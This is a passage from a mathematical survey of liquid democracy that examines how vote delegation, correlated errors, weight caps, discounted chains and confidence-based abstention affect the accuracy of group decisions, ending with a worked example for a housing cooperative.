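Mooers and colleagues study the same effect in a group of three. The two non-experts sometimes receive the same information, while the expert's is always independent. If the non-experts have competence 0.65 and the expert 0.7, direct voting is right 74% of the time when all three are independent. When the non-experts share their information, they vote alike and outvote the expert, so the group is right 65% of the time. If one of them delegates to the expert, the group is right 70% of the time. On average, delegation is therefore more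 accurate if the chance of shared information is above about 45%. As in their main model, though, the voters can settle on delegating when direct voting would be more accurate.

Delegation can improve accuracy even when the delegates are no better informed than the voters who choose them. Suppose that all nine members of a committee have competence 0.6, and that five of them have read the same report and always vote alike, while the other four vote independently. The five are a majority, so the committee is right 60% of the time. If four of the five each delegate to a different independent member, those four members cast two votes each and the remaining reader of the report casts one. The committee then decides exactly as five independent voters would, and is right 68% of the time. The rules that require a better-informed delegate would forbid all four delegations.

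### A public signal that arrives after delegation

Gilbert and colleagues add correlated errors to the theory of delegation. In their model, voters must finalize their delegations before a public event changes how reliable each voter is. The event is a signal that is either 0 or 1, and the people who still hold votes cast them once it is known. For example, a DAO might close its delegation window before a security audit comes out.

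Each voter therefore has two competences, one for each value of the signal. A voter at (1, 0.4) is always right under signal 0 and right 40% of the time under signal 1. If the two values are equally likely, as in all the examples below, that voter's average competence is 0.7. Voters err independently given the signal, but their errors are correlated overall because the same signal affects them all.

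The do-no-harm requirement now has two versions. The first applies to accuracy averaged over both values of the signal. The second is stricter because it requires any loss to vanish under each value separately. For example, a rule that gains ten points of accuracy under signal 0 and loses ten under signal 1 can meet the first version when the two values are equally likely, but it fails the second.

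#### The delegate at (1, 0.4)

Delegating to the voter with the highest average competence can make a group less accurate. Gilbert and colleagues give two examples, both on complete networks. In one, a single voter has competence 1 under signal 0 and 0.4 under signal 1, while everyone else has competence 0.6 under both. If the group is large, direct voting is almost always right under either signal. But the single voter has the highest average competence, 0.7, so everyone else delegates to that person. The group is then right 100% of the time under signal 0 and 40% under signal 1, for an average of 70%, about 30 points lower than under direct voting.

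The loss here comes from concentrating votes in one delegate, as it did on the complete network with a single expert, and not from correlation. If the delegate had a competence of 0.7 under both signals, everyone would still delegate to that person, and the group would still be right 70% of the time.

The varying competence matters only if we look at each signal separately. Under signal 1, the loss is 60 points with the delegate at (1, 0.4) and 30 points with the steady delegate. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the loss under the worse signal can come arbitrarily close to 100 points. This happens if the delegate is almost always wrong under signal 1 and the other voters are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

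#### Delegating to people with a lower average

The other counterexample does depend on correlation. Half of the voters, the steady group, have competence 0.6 under both signals. The other half have competence 0.3 under signal 0 and 1 under signal 1, for an average of 0.65. Under signal 1, about 80% of direct votes are correct, and the majority is right. Under signal 0, only 45% are correct, and the majority in a large group is almost always wrong. Direct voting is therefore right half the time.

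Now suppose each voter at (0.3, 1) delegates to a different member of the steady group. The average competence behind the votes falls from 0.625 to 0.6, but accuracy rises from about 1/2 to nearly 1 because the average is now 0.6 under both signals. With 1,000 voters, 500 of them cast two votes each. The expected number of correct votes is 600, with a standard deviation of 22, so the majority is practically always right.

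If the voters at (0.3, 1) were instead each right with probability 0.65, independently of one another, direct voting would almost always be right and delegation could add almost nothing. Delegation helps here because it takes votes away from people who are all likely to be wrong at the same time.

### Correlation without concentration

A third case isolates the harm that correlation can do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 voters are at (1, 0.4), and the other 900, who have a steady competence of 0.6, delegate evenly to them, so that each delegate casts ten votes. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the result if the 100 delegates instead had a steady, independent competence of 0.7.

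| Arrangement | Average competence behind the votes | Largest weight | Accuracy under signal 0 | Accuracy under signal 1 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct voting | 0.61 | 1 | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| The 900 delegate to the 100 at (1, 0.4) | 0.70 | 10 | 100% | 2% | 51% |
| The 900 delegate to 100 people at a steady 0.7 | 0.70 | 10 | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

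Under direct voting, signal 1 barely reduces accuracy, because the 100 cast only a tenth of the votes. The expected number of correct votes is still 580, about five standard deviations above half. After delegation, the 100 cast every vote, and the expected number of correct votes under signal 1 falls to 400, which is less than half.

The lower two rows have the same average competence, weights and number of final voters. They differ by 49 points because errors are correlated in one and independent in the other. A larger electorate doesn't help. With a million voters in the same proportions, 100,000 delegates would have ten votes each, and direct voting would almost always be right while delegation would be right half the time.

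This case satisfies both conditions that rule out a lasting loss in Halpern's model, where errors are independent. The largest weight becomes a negligible share of the votes, and average competence rises by 0.09. If voters judged one another by average competence, the case would also pass the threshold test that Chatterjee and colleagues use on complete networks. Every steady voter approves a tenth of the electorate, so they could all delegate under a rule that requires approving at least 5% of the electorate.

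The harm requires a lot of delegation. Under signal 1, the expected share of correct votes is 0.6 minus 0.2 times the share of votes cast by the people at (1, 0.4). It falls below one half only when they cast more than half of all votes, which happens when more than about 44% of the steady voters delegate to them. Below that level, a large group is still almost always right. The delegation rates of around 46% among acquaintances in the experiments would be just high enough to cause the harm if all the delegated votes went to the people at (1, 0.4).

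### Three rules for delegating before the signal

Gilbert and colleagues propose three rules that compare competences under each signal instead of comparing averages.

#### Better under both signals

Under the most cautious rule, a voter delegates only if enough neighbours are more competent than the voter by a fixed margin whichever signal arrives, and then picks one of those neighbours at random. In the 10% case, nobody would delegate, because the people at (1, 0.4) are less competent than the steady voters under signal 1.

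Once the signal is known, errors are independent and every vote has moved to a more competent person, so the theorems for independent voters should apply to each signal separately. The abstract states that the rule inherits all of their guarantees, but the paper's theorem adds a condition. Voters now choose from a subset of the neighbours they would approve under any one signal, and the older result must still hold under this narrower choice. The theorem of Chatterjee and colleagues on networks with a bounded maximum degree meets this condition. Results that assume a random choice among all approved neighbours still need to be checked against it.

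The rule's weakness is that it may allow very little delegation. If the people who do best under signal 0 do worst under signal 1, there may be no one who qualifies as a delegate.

#### Much better under one signal, not much worse under the other

A more permissive rule also lets voters delegate to neighbours who are better by at least α under one signal and worse by at most a tolerance β under the other. A voter with too few neighbours of the safest kind considers two sets of these neighbours, those who are better under signal 0 and those who are better under signal 1. If both sets are large enough, the voter picks one at random and delegates to a random member of it.

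For example, suppose 100 voters have competence (1, 0.4), another 100 have competence (0.4, 1), and 800 have a steady competence of 0.6. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, the steady voters accept both groups as delegates and send about half their votes to each. Under either signal, half of the delegates are always right and the rest are right 40% of the time. Their average competence is 0.7, so the collective decision is practically always right. In the 10% case, where only the (1, 0.4) group exists, everyone votes under this rule.

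More generally, let λ be the probability of choosing the set that does well under signal 0. If the margin α and tolerance β are the same for both signals, the delegate's expected competence rises by at least λα − (1 − λ)β under signal 0 and (1 − λ)α − λβ under signal 1. With α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and λ = 1/2, it rises by at least 0.05 under each signal. Some λ makes both lower bounds positive whenever α is greater than β. If the margins and tolerances differ between signals, such a λ exists when the product of the two margins exceeds the product of the two tolerances.

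Gilbert and colleagues show that, under the same condition, every delegation goes to a voter with a higher suitably weighted sum of the two competences, so delegations can't form a cycle. They also prove that the expected improvement remains when delegates pass votes on.

These results guarantee the competence behind the votes but not the group's accuracy, which also requires the weights to stay small and the voters' random choices to come out close to their expected balance. Gilbert and colleagues prove a limit on weights for networks where no more than a fixed number of people know any given voter, but the limit is very loose. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, chains may have up to 20 delegations. Even if only two people know each voter, the formula allows a single delegate about 2.1 million votes, more than the total in an electorate of a million.

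#### Certified paths

The last rule lets voters consider delegates beyond their immediate neighbours. Under each signal, a link scores +1 if the neighbour is better by at least α, and −1 if the neighbour falls short of that but is no more than β worse. Voters can't use a link if the neighbour is more than β worse under either signal. Over several rounds, voters tell their neighbours the scores of the paths they have found. A voter delegates along a path only if its link scores add up to at least zero under both signals and more than zero under at least one.

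With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a voter at (0.45, 0.6) could delegate to a neighbour at (0.7, 0.55), who delegates to someone at (0.95, 0.8). The two links score (+1, −1) and (+1, +1), for a total of (2, 0). The most cautious rule would forbid the first delegation because the neighbour is slightly worse than the voter under signal 1, even though the final delegate is better than the voter under both signals.

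If α is greater than β, this rule produces no cycles, and every delegated vote ends with somebody who is better by at least α − β under each signal. It also limits how many votes one person can hold when few people know any one voter, though with the same margins and two people knowing each voter, the limit is about 4.2 million votes. Gilbert and colleagues consider this rule the most promising route to a full guarantee of accuracy. They prove that the group is almost always right when the expected number of correct votes is far enough above half. For closer contests, they rely on the earlier argument for independent voters.

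None of the three rules would produce the helpful delegations in the counterexample with the voters at (0.3, 1). Neither group is better under both signals, so the most cautious rule and certified paths would not allow delegation, and neither group has the two kinds of neighbour that the more permissive rule requires. Everyone would vote directly, and the group as a whole would be right half the time. The rules avoid a known kind of harm but also miss some large gains.

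### What voters would have to know

Many events may affect a real vote, and the rules become harder to satisfy as the number of possible signals grows. Under the most cautious rule, a delegate must be better for every signal. For the more permissive rule, if all m signals have the same margin α and tolerance β, the condition is α > (m − 1)β. With a tolerance of 0.1, the margin must be above 0.1 for two signals, 0.4 for five, and 0.9 for ten.

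Gilbert and colleagues note that some hidden variable can represent any pattern of correlation, but it may need so many values that no voter could use it. Their model also assumes that the signal accounts for all the dependence between voters. If the delegates share a second source that the model leaves out, their errors remain correlated after the signal is known, and the guarantees no longer follow.

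The model's largest assumption is that voters are given four correct yes-or-no labels for each neighbour: under each signal, whether that person is better by the margin and whether they are worse by more than the tolerance. The rules require these labels, but they don't require voters to know anybody's competence as a number. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a system of calibration, reputation or certification could supply the labels, but leave open how anyone would learn them or how voters might respond strategically to them.

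An organisation can't use overall track records to tell somebody at (1, 0.4) from somebody at a steady 0.7, because both will have been right about 70% of the time. It must sort past decisions by the kind of signal that preceded them and know which decisions turned out to be correct. Even then, it needs about 65 decisions under signal 1 to distinguish a competence of 0.4 from one of 0.6 with a 5% chance of error either way. That requires a record of about 130 decisions for every potential delegate if signal 1 arrives half the time, and about 1,300 if it arrives one time in twenty, as a seriously misleading audit might.

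## Designing delegation rules that do not reduce accuracy

Few organisations keep records detailed enough for the rules just described. Simpler remedies are to limit how many votes one person can cast, reduce the weight of delegated votes, or ask uninformed members not to vote. Most need an organiser who can see everybody's delegations. Approval thresholds don't, but they avoid reducing accuracy only on some kinds of network. Finding the most accurate arrangement is NP-hard, so these remedies are designed only to be no less accurate than direct voting.

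### A cap on weight

Kahng and colleagues follow their impossibility theorem with a rule that avoids it, called Greedy Cap. Each voter submits a list of approved neighbours, and the organiser sets a cap of C votes per person. The organiser then does the following:

1. Find the person whom the largest number of remaining voters approve.
2. Select all of those voters, or only C − 1 of them if there are more than that.
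3. Delegate the selected votes to that person, and remove everyone involved from the list.
4. Repeat until nobody is left.

Anyone who runs out of approved neighbours votes directly. Each vote can be delegated only once, and no voter's weight can exceed the cap C. On a star with a thousand leaves and a cap of four, three leaves delegate to the centre and the other 997 vote directly. The organiser has to know who approves whom, but doesn't need a numerical measure of anyone's competence.

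Kahng and colleagues prove that Greedy Cap does no harm and has positive gain under two main conditions. All competences must lie between β and 1 − β for some fixed β above zero, and the cap must grow without limit but more slowly than √(ln n). The margin α must also be below 1 − 2β, since otherwise nobody could approve anyone.

A simple example shows that Greedy Cap can have positive gain. Suppose the electorate consists of pairs in which a voter of competence 0.4 knows one of competence 0.6. Direct voting is right half the time. Under Greedy Cap, the better voter in each pair casts two votes, so a large electorate is almost always right.

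The proof that the rule does no harm considers three situations:

- **The direct vote is not close.** The expected number of correct votes is more than n/ln n away from half. The cap keeps the standard deviation below about ½√(nC), which is much smaller. If direct voting is almost always right, delegation is too, and if direct voting is almost always wrong, delegation has nothing to lose.
- **The direct vote is close and many people delegate.** Each delegation adds at least α to the expected number of correct votes, and together they outweigh the larger spread.
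- **The direct vote is close and few people delegate.** The expected number doesn't fall and the variance hardly changes, so accuracy hardly changes either.

The dividing line between "many" and "few" can meet both requirements only if the cap C grows more slowly than √(ln n), which is about 3.7 for a million voters and 4.8 for eight billion. This condition limits how fast the cap can grow and doesn't set its value for any particular electorate, but it suggests that each person could hold only a handful of votes.

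A closer calculation suggests that the cap can be much looser. If d voters delegate, the expected number of correct votes rises by at least αd. A delegate of weight w has received w − 1 votes and adds w² − 1 = (w − 1)(w + 1) to the sum of squared weights, which is at most C + 1 for each vote received. The variance therefore rises by at most d(C + 1)/4. Let s be the standard deviation under direct voting, and suppose that direct voting is right more often than not. Combining the two effects shows that delegation can lower the ratio of margin to standard deviation only if that ratio is already above

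8αs ÷ (C + 1),

and that it never pushes the ratio below this level. Since s grows in proportion to √n, the level rises without limit as long as the cap grows more slowly than √n.

For a million voters with competences between 0.2 and 0.8, s is at least 400. With α = 0.1 and a cap of 100, the level is about 3.2, so Greedy Cap is either at least as accurate as direct voting or right more than 99.9% of the time. The guarantee is much weaker for small groups. With 100 voters and a cap of four, the level is only 0.64, which corresponds to an accuracy of 74%, so a group of that size needs to check its own delegations.

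#### Why competences must stay away from 0 and 1

Kahng and colleagues also give an example in which delegation reduces accuracy when the first condition is not met. In a group of 2k + 1 voters, k are always right and k − 1 are always wrong. The remaining two have competences 1/3 and 2/3, and the less competent one knows the other. Under direct voting, the group is right if at least one of these two is right, which has probability 1 − (2/3 × 1/3) = 7/9. With any cap of two or more, Greedy Cap gives both votes to the better voter, and the group is right with probability 2/3.

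The loss is 1/9 at every group size because all the other votes are certain and the outcome always depends on the same two people. In a large group whose members are all somewhat unpredictable, random variation in the other votes would make these two very unlikely to decide the result.

#### What a cap costs

A cap on how many votes one person can hold forces some people to vote when they would rather delegate. *Characterizing Properties and Trade-offs of Centralized Delegation Mechanisms in Liquid Democracy* (Brubach, Ballarin and Nazeer, 2022) defines a right to delegate, under which anyone with a chain of acceptable delegates leading to a person who votes must be able to delegate. The paper proves that no rule can guarantee this right and also impose a cap smaller than the whole group, because if everybody names the same person, honouring every request gives that person all the votes.

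When a cap prevents people from choosing their preferred delegate, they can also ask that delegate how to vote and copy the answer. Gölz and colleagues reject caps because copying preserves the delegate's influence and makes it harder to see.

An organiser can ask more people to vote instead of refusing particular delegations. *The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy* (Alouf-Heffetz, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) assigns each person a cost for voting and a cost for delegating, such as the time needed to study the issue. The organiser looks for the lowest-cost set of voters that gives everybody else a chain of trust leading to one of them. If each person names at most one delegate, a computer can solve this efficiently, even with a limit on voting weights. If people may name more, most versions of the problem become NP-hard. The model is about representation, so it may select people who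 have low costs and are widely trusted but are not well informed.

### Several possible delegates

Gölz and colleagues prefer a voluntary approach. Voters who trust several people equally name all of them, and the organiser picks one for each voter to minimise the largest number of votes that any one person carries. The organiser must use as many votes as possible, even if discarding some would lower that number.

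In the urn process behind upward delegation, the first of a million voters can expect about 1,100 votes if half of them delegate. If each delegating voter names two people instead of one, the largest number of votes one person holds is about log₂(ln n) plus a constant, where n is the number of voters. The first term is only 3.8 for a million voters. This result doesn't include the value of the constant, so we know how slowly the largest number grows but not its exact size.

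The improvement comes from the power of two choices. If n balls fall into n bins at random, the fullest bin holds roughly ln n/ln ln n balls. If each ball instead goes into the emptier of two random bins, the fullest holds only about ln ln n. Gölz and colleagues prove their result for a similarly simple method, which traces each of a voter's two nominations to the person who would finally cast the vote and selects whichever person has less weight so far.

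Their simulations used up to 5,000 voters and averaged 100 runs per setting. People who already had many nominations attracted more, following the formula Li and Pournaras used for herding, where γ is the strength of the effect. For γ up to 1, having voters name two people instead of one reduced the largest weight considerably. A third name added little, and much of the benefit remained when only some voters named two. Choosing at random between the two names was about as bad as having one name, so the organiser has to compare the two people's weights.

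The method failed at γ = 2, where 99% of delegating voters named the same person twice and nearly all of them chose the heaviest voter. Most estimates of herding on other online networks are below 1, so if delegation is similar, two names should usually be enough to help.

Making the largest weight as small as possible is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing a result within a factor of ½ log₂ V of the minimum, where V is the number of final voters. This difficulty matters little in practice, because Gölz and colleagues could compute exact solutions for groups as large as any that had used liquid democracy by 2018.

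They did not measure accuracy, because their model has no correct answer, but the earlier example of 1,000 voters shows how the method could improve it. When 900 people delegated to ten of the 100 better-informed voters, the group was right 83% of the time. Suppose each of the 900 had also named one of the other ninety as a second choice, with these choices spread evenly. The organiser could then give all 100 delegates ten votes each, and accuracy would rise to 98%. Accuracy improves here because all 100 are equally competent. If people's second choices are much less informed than their first, balancing the weights also lowers the average competence behind the votes.

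An organiser who assigns delegates could favour one side. Gölz and colleagues propose a two-stage process to prevent this. Members first either name possible delegates or register to vote. The organiser then assigns the delegations before anyone casts a ballot. Members who dislike their assigned delegate can still vote themselves.

### Votes that lose weight along a chain

Viscous democracy leaves the choice of delegate alone but reduces a vote's value each time someone passes it on. If each step multiplies the vote by a factor f between 0 and 1, a final voter's weight is

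1 + Σfᵈ, summed over everyone whose vote reaches that person,

where d is the number of steps the vote has travelled. At f = 1 this is ordinary liquid democracy. At f = 0 delegated votes disappear. *Optimizing Viscous Democracy* calls that case direct democracy, but it differs from direct voting as defined here because people who delegate lose their votes. It amounts to abstention.

One example in the paper has three final voters, A, B and C, at the ends of chains of five, two and two people. A has a competence of 0.9, and B and C each have 0.8. At f = 1, A casts five of the nine votes and decides the outcome, so the group is right 90% of the time. When f falls below 0.848, B and C together outweigh A. Any two of the three can then decide the outcome, and accuracy rises to 92.8%. The discount helps only because B and C are nearly as competent as A. If B and C each had a competence of 0.4,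 the same change would lower accuracy from 90% to 59%.

In another example, accuracy is highest at an intermediate value of f. Six voters with competence 0.8 have four direct followers each, while three voters with competence 0.5 each stand at the end of a separate chain of 30 people. At f = 1, the three less competent voters hold 90 of the 120 votes, and the group is right about 55% of the time. At f = 0, all nine final voters count equally, and accuracy is 91%. When f is between about 0.25 and 0.5, accuracy is 94%, because direct followers keep much of their weight while the long chains lose most of theirs.

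The paper also simulates delegation on random networks of 100 voters and on seven real networks with 34 to 1,589 nodes. When average competence was below one half, the best factor was usually 1. When it was above one half, the best factor was often between 0 and 0.5, and accuracy improved by as much as 10% to 20%. These gains are relative to ordinary liquid democracy, so they don't show that viscous democracy beats direct voting, which also does well when average competence is above one half.

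The discount also doesn't help in the original star, where the centre is the only final voter and decides the outcome whatever f is. Discounting reduces the influence of long chains, but the impossibility proof doesn't depend on them.

Applying the rule requires no information about competence, but choosing a good factor does. Average competence was the best single predictor of the optimal factor, but still a poor one. The larger drawback is that members no longer have equal votes. At f = 0.5, someone three steps from a final voter has only an eighth of a vote. The paper acknowledges that this may rule out viscous democracy where equality is essential, and recommends it for tasks such as predicting prices or choosing investments.

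### Weights that match competence

An organiser who knows everyone's competence can aim for the best possible weights. Zhang and Grossi start from the ideal weights given earlier, proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), and scale them to add up to n. Anyone whose ideal weight is below 1 keeps that fraction of a vote and gives the rest to the people whose ideal weights are above 1, in proportion to how far each of those weights exceeds 1.

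For the group of five with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the two best members get a weight of 1.96 each and the other three get 0.36. The two experts decide whenever they agree, and the other three settle the matter when they don't. The group is right with probability

0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927.

Direct voting has an accuracy of 0.877. In the best arrangement with undivided votes, one of the weaker members delegates to one of the experts, which raises accuracy to 0.918.

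Zhang and Grossi describe the fractions as probabilities of delegating, but the ballots must be weighted by the fractions themselves. If each member instead drew a delegate at random, no vote would be divided, so average accuracy could not exceed 0.918.

The method is optimal only if voters err independently, the organiser's figures are correct, and anyone may delegate to anyone. In this group a mistake would reduce accuracy only slightly. If the two supposed experts really had competence 0.6, accuracy would be 67.1%, compared with 68.3% under direct voting. But the organiser decides how much of each person's vote to transfer and to whom, which leaves members almost no say. Zhang and Grossi find that when people choose the fractions themselves to get the most competent representation, the results can be as bad as with undivided votes.

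### What different rules offer voters

Brubach and colleagues compare five delegation rules by what each lets voters do and understand. The rules are Greedy Cap, the method of Gölz and colleagues, LiquidFeedback, Google Votes and breadth-first delegation. Google employees used Google Votes from 2012 to 2015 to decide things like meals and project logos. Breadth-first delegation sends a vote along the shortest available chain, even if that chain begins with the voter's last choice of delegate.

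| Rule | What voters submit | Limit on weight | Right to delegate | Predictable for voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiquidFeedback | One name | None | Yes | Yes |
| Google Votes | Ranked list | None | Yes | Unclear |
| Breadth-first delegation | Ranked list | None | Yes | Yes |
| Greedy Cap | Unranked list | Fixed cap | No | Yes |
| Gölz and colleagues | Unranked list | As low as possible | Yes | No |

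A rule is predictable in this sense if switching to delegates who gave more support to an option last time can't reduce that option's expected votes. The method of Gölz and colleagues isn't predictable because one person's change of nominations can lead the organiser to reassign other people's votes. The method can also produce several equally balanced assignments with different winners, and the choice between them is arbitrary. Greedy Cap has a similar problem when more people approve a delegate than the cap allows, but the organiser can solve it by drawing lots.

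The three rules that leave weights unlimited don't protect against the losses described earlier. The other two provide some protection, but one takes away the right to delegate. The other makes it harder for voters to hold delegates to account, because voters can't foresee what changing their delegate will do.

### Voting only when confident

Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a jury theorem for voters who can abstain. Each voter has a fixed competence but doesn't know it. They estimate it through a series of practice tasks, updating the estimate after learning whether they got each one right. In the final round, they vote only if they are sufficiently confident that their competence is above one half.

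Someone who starts with no opinion about their own competence and gets three of five tasks right will be about 65% confident of being better than a coin toss. That person votes if the confidence required to vote is 50% and abstains if it is 75%.

In Karge's simulations, half the voters have competence 0.35 and half have 0.75, and all complete 19 practice tasks. With a threshold of 50%, people vote only if they get at least ten right. About 99% of the better half and 9% of the worse half do so, which raises the average competence of those who vote from 0.55 to about 0.72. In a group of 50, accuracy rises from about 78% to more than 99%. Very high thresholds reduce accuracy because many good voters also abstain.

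Karge also derives a minimum accuracy for any group. If vᵢ is the probability that voter i takes part and T is the number of rounds including the final one, the group is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−M² ÷ (2Σ[(T − 1)(2pᵢ − 1)² + 4])), where M = Σ(2pᵢ − 1)vᵢ.

M is the expected lead of correct over incorrect votes. This guarantee is very loose, since it is only 17% for the group of 50 and takes about 1,200 voters to reach 99%. It can also weaken as practice continues, because T is in the denominator. Since the final votes are independent across voters in this model, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler and better minimum for the probability of a correct majority, 1 − exp(−M²/(2N)) for N voters. This minimum is 75% for the group of 50 and reaches 99% with about 170 voters.

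Under the theorem, accuracy also tends to 1 as the group grows, provided average competence stays a fixed amount above one half and every competent voter has at least some minimum probability of taking part. This holds if everyone applies the same standard, but standards can differ in the model. Suppose the better half vote only after getting 16 of 19 tasks right, while the worse half are so confident that they always vote. Only 26% of the better half then take part, and a large group is almost always wrong. The two conditions don't exclude this case, so an organisation should set one threshold for everybody.

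Karge contrasts abstention with liquid democracy, where a few delegates can collect too many votes. Abstention avoids that problem, but it requires practice tasks that resemble the real decision and have known answers. It can also remove useful judgements, as in the group of three that Mooers and colleagues studied.

The voting rule is intended for groups of AI language models, which sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. Karge cites a 2025 OpenAI study in which Kalai and colleagues argue that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards models for guessing instead of admitting that they don't know. Under the rule, a model that had done badly on practice tasks would abstain, and Karge derives an upper limit on the probability that the group accepts a false claim.

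Karge leaves tests on actual models to future work. The voters could be different models or several lines of reasoning from one model. The theorem fits the second option poorly because it assumes independent errors, and lines of reasoning from one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

### A check before the vote

Limit results for large electorates can't be relied on for a group of about a hundred, but an organiser can calculate the effect of the actual delegations in a group that small. For example, suppose a housing cooperative with 101 members must decide which of two heating systems will cost less over ten years, and members register their delegations a week before the vote.

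The organiser first estimates members' competence from 20 earlier purchasing questions whose answers are now known. Twenty answers are too few to judge an individual, since the typical error is about ten percentage points. Pooling the answers of similar members reduces this error to about three points for a group of ten and one point for a group of 91, if the members err independently. The organiser should select the informed members using one set of questions and measure their competence using another, because otherwise people chosen for their high scores will look better than they are, as the experts did in the experiment with moving dots.

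The estimates are 0.75 for the engineer Vera, 0.70 for nine other informed members, and 0.55 for the remaining 91. Thirty of the 91 have delegated to Vera, and ten each to Wim and Yara, who are among the nine. Vera therefore has weight 31, and Wim and Yara have weight 11 each.

Under direct voting, the expected number of correct votes is 0.75 + 9 × 0.70 + 91 × 0.55 = 57.1, with a standard deviation of 5.0. This mean is 1.33 standard deviations above half the votes, so the group is right 91% of the time. With the registered delegations, the mean rises to 66.1, but the standard deviation rises to 15.6. The mean is then only 1.00 standard deviation above half, and accuracy falls to about 84%.

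The second figure is too high because the normal approximation is poor when one person holds 31 votes. Considering Vera's vote separately gives a better estimate. The group is right 99.9% of the time when she is right but only 19% of the time when she is wrong, so its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 0.999 + 0.25 × 0.19, or about 80%. For more complicated delegations, the organiser can have a computer draw everybody's vote at random 10,000 times and count the correct decisions.

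The registered delegations would therefore reduce the cooperative's accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Instead of suspending delegation, the organiser could cap each delegate at five votes, in which case 38 of the 50 people who delegated would vote personally. Alternatively, the organiser could spread the 50 delegations evenly over the ten informed members, if the people delegating agree to accept any of the ten.

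| Arrangement | Largest weight | Mean correct votes | Standard deviation | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct voting | 1 | 57.1 | 5.0 | 91% |
| Delegations as registered | 31 | 66.1 | 15.6 | 80% |
| Cap of five votes | 5 | 59.1 | 6.0 | 92% |
| Delegations spread over ten people | 6 | 64.9 | 9.2 | 93% |

The differences between direct voting and the last two rows are so small that a mistaken estimate could reverse them, so the organiser repeats the calculation with less favourable assumptions, changing one at a time. The last calculation assumes that the ten informed members all relied on the same consultant's report, so they always vote alike and are right 70% of the time.

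| Assumption | Direct voting | As registered | Cap of five | Spread over ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 91% | 80% | 92% | 93% |
| The 91 others have competence 0.50 | 66% | 77% | 78% | 90% |
| The ten informed members have competence 0.60 | 87% | 64% | 83% | 79% |
| The ten informed members always vote alike | 82% | 70% | 72% | 70% |

The cap does better than the registered delegations in every row, so the organiser should not keep the registered delegations unchanged. The choice among the other three arrangements depends on which estimate is least certain. If the main doubt is whether ordinary members know anything about heating, spreading the delegations is best, since it would gain 24 points over direct voting if they know nothing. If the main doubt is about the informed members, the cooperative should suspend delegation for this vote.

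The earlier questions can help settle this. If the ten informed members usually got the same questions wrong, the last row is the most relevant, and neither a cap nor an even spread will make delegation as accurate as direct voting. The rules for correlated errors would require much longer records, but 20 questions may be enough to show that ten people are repeating one source.
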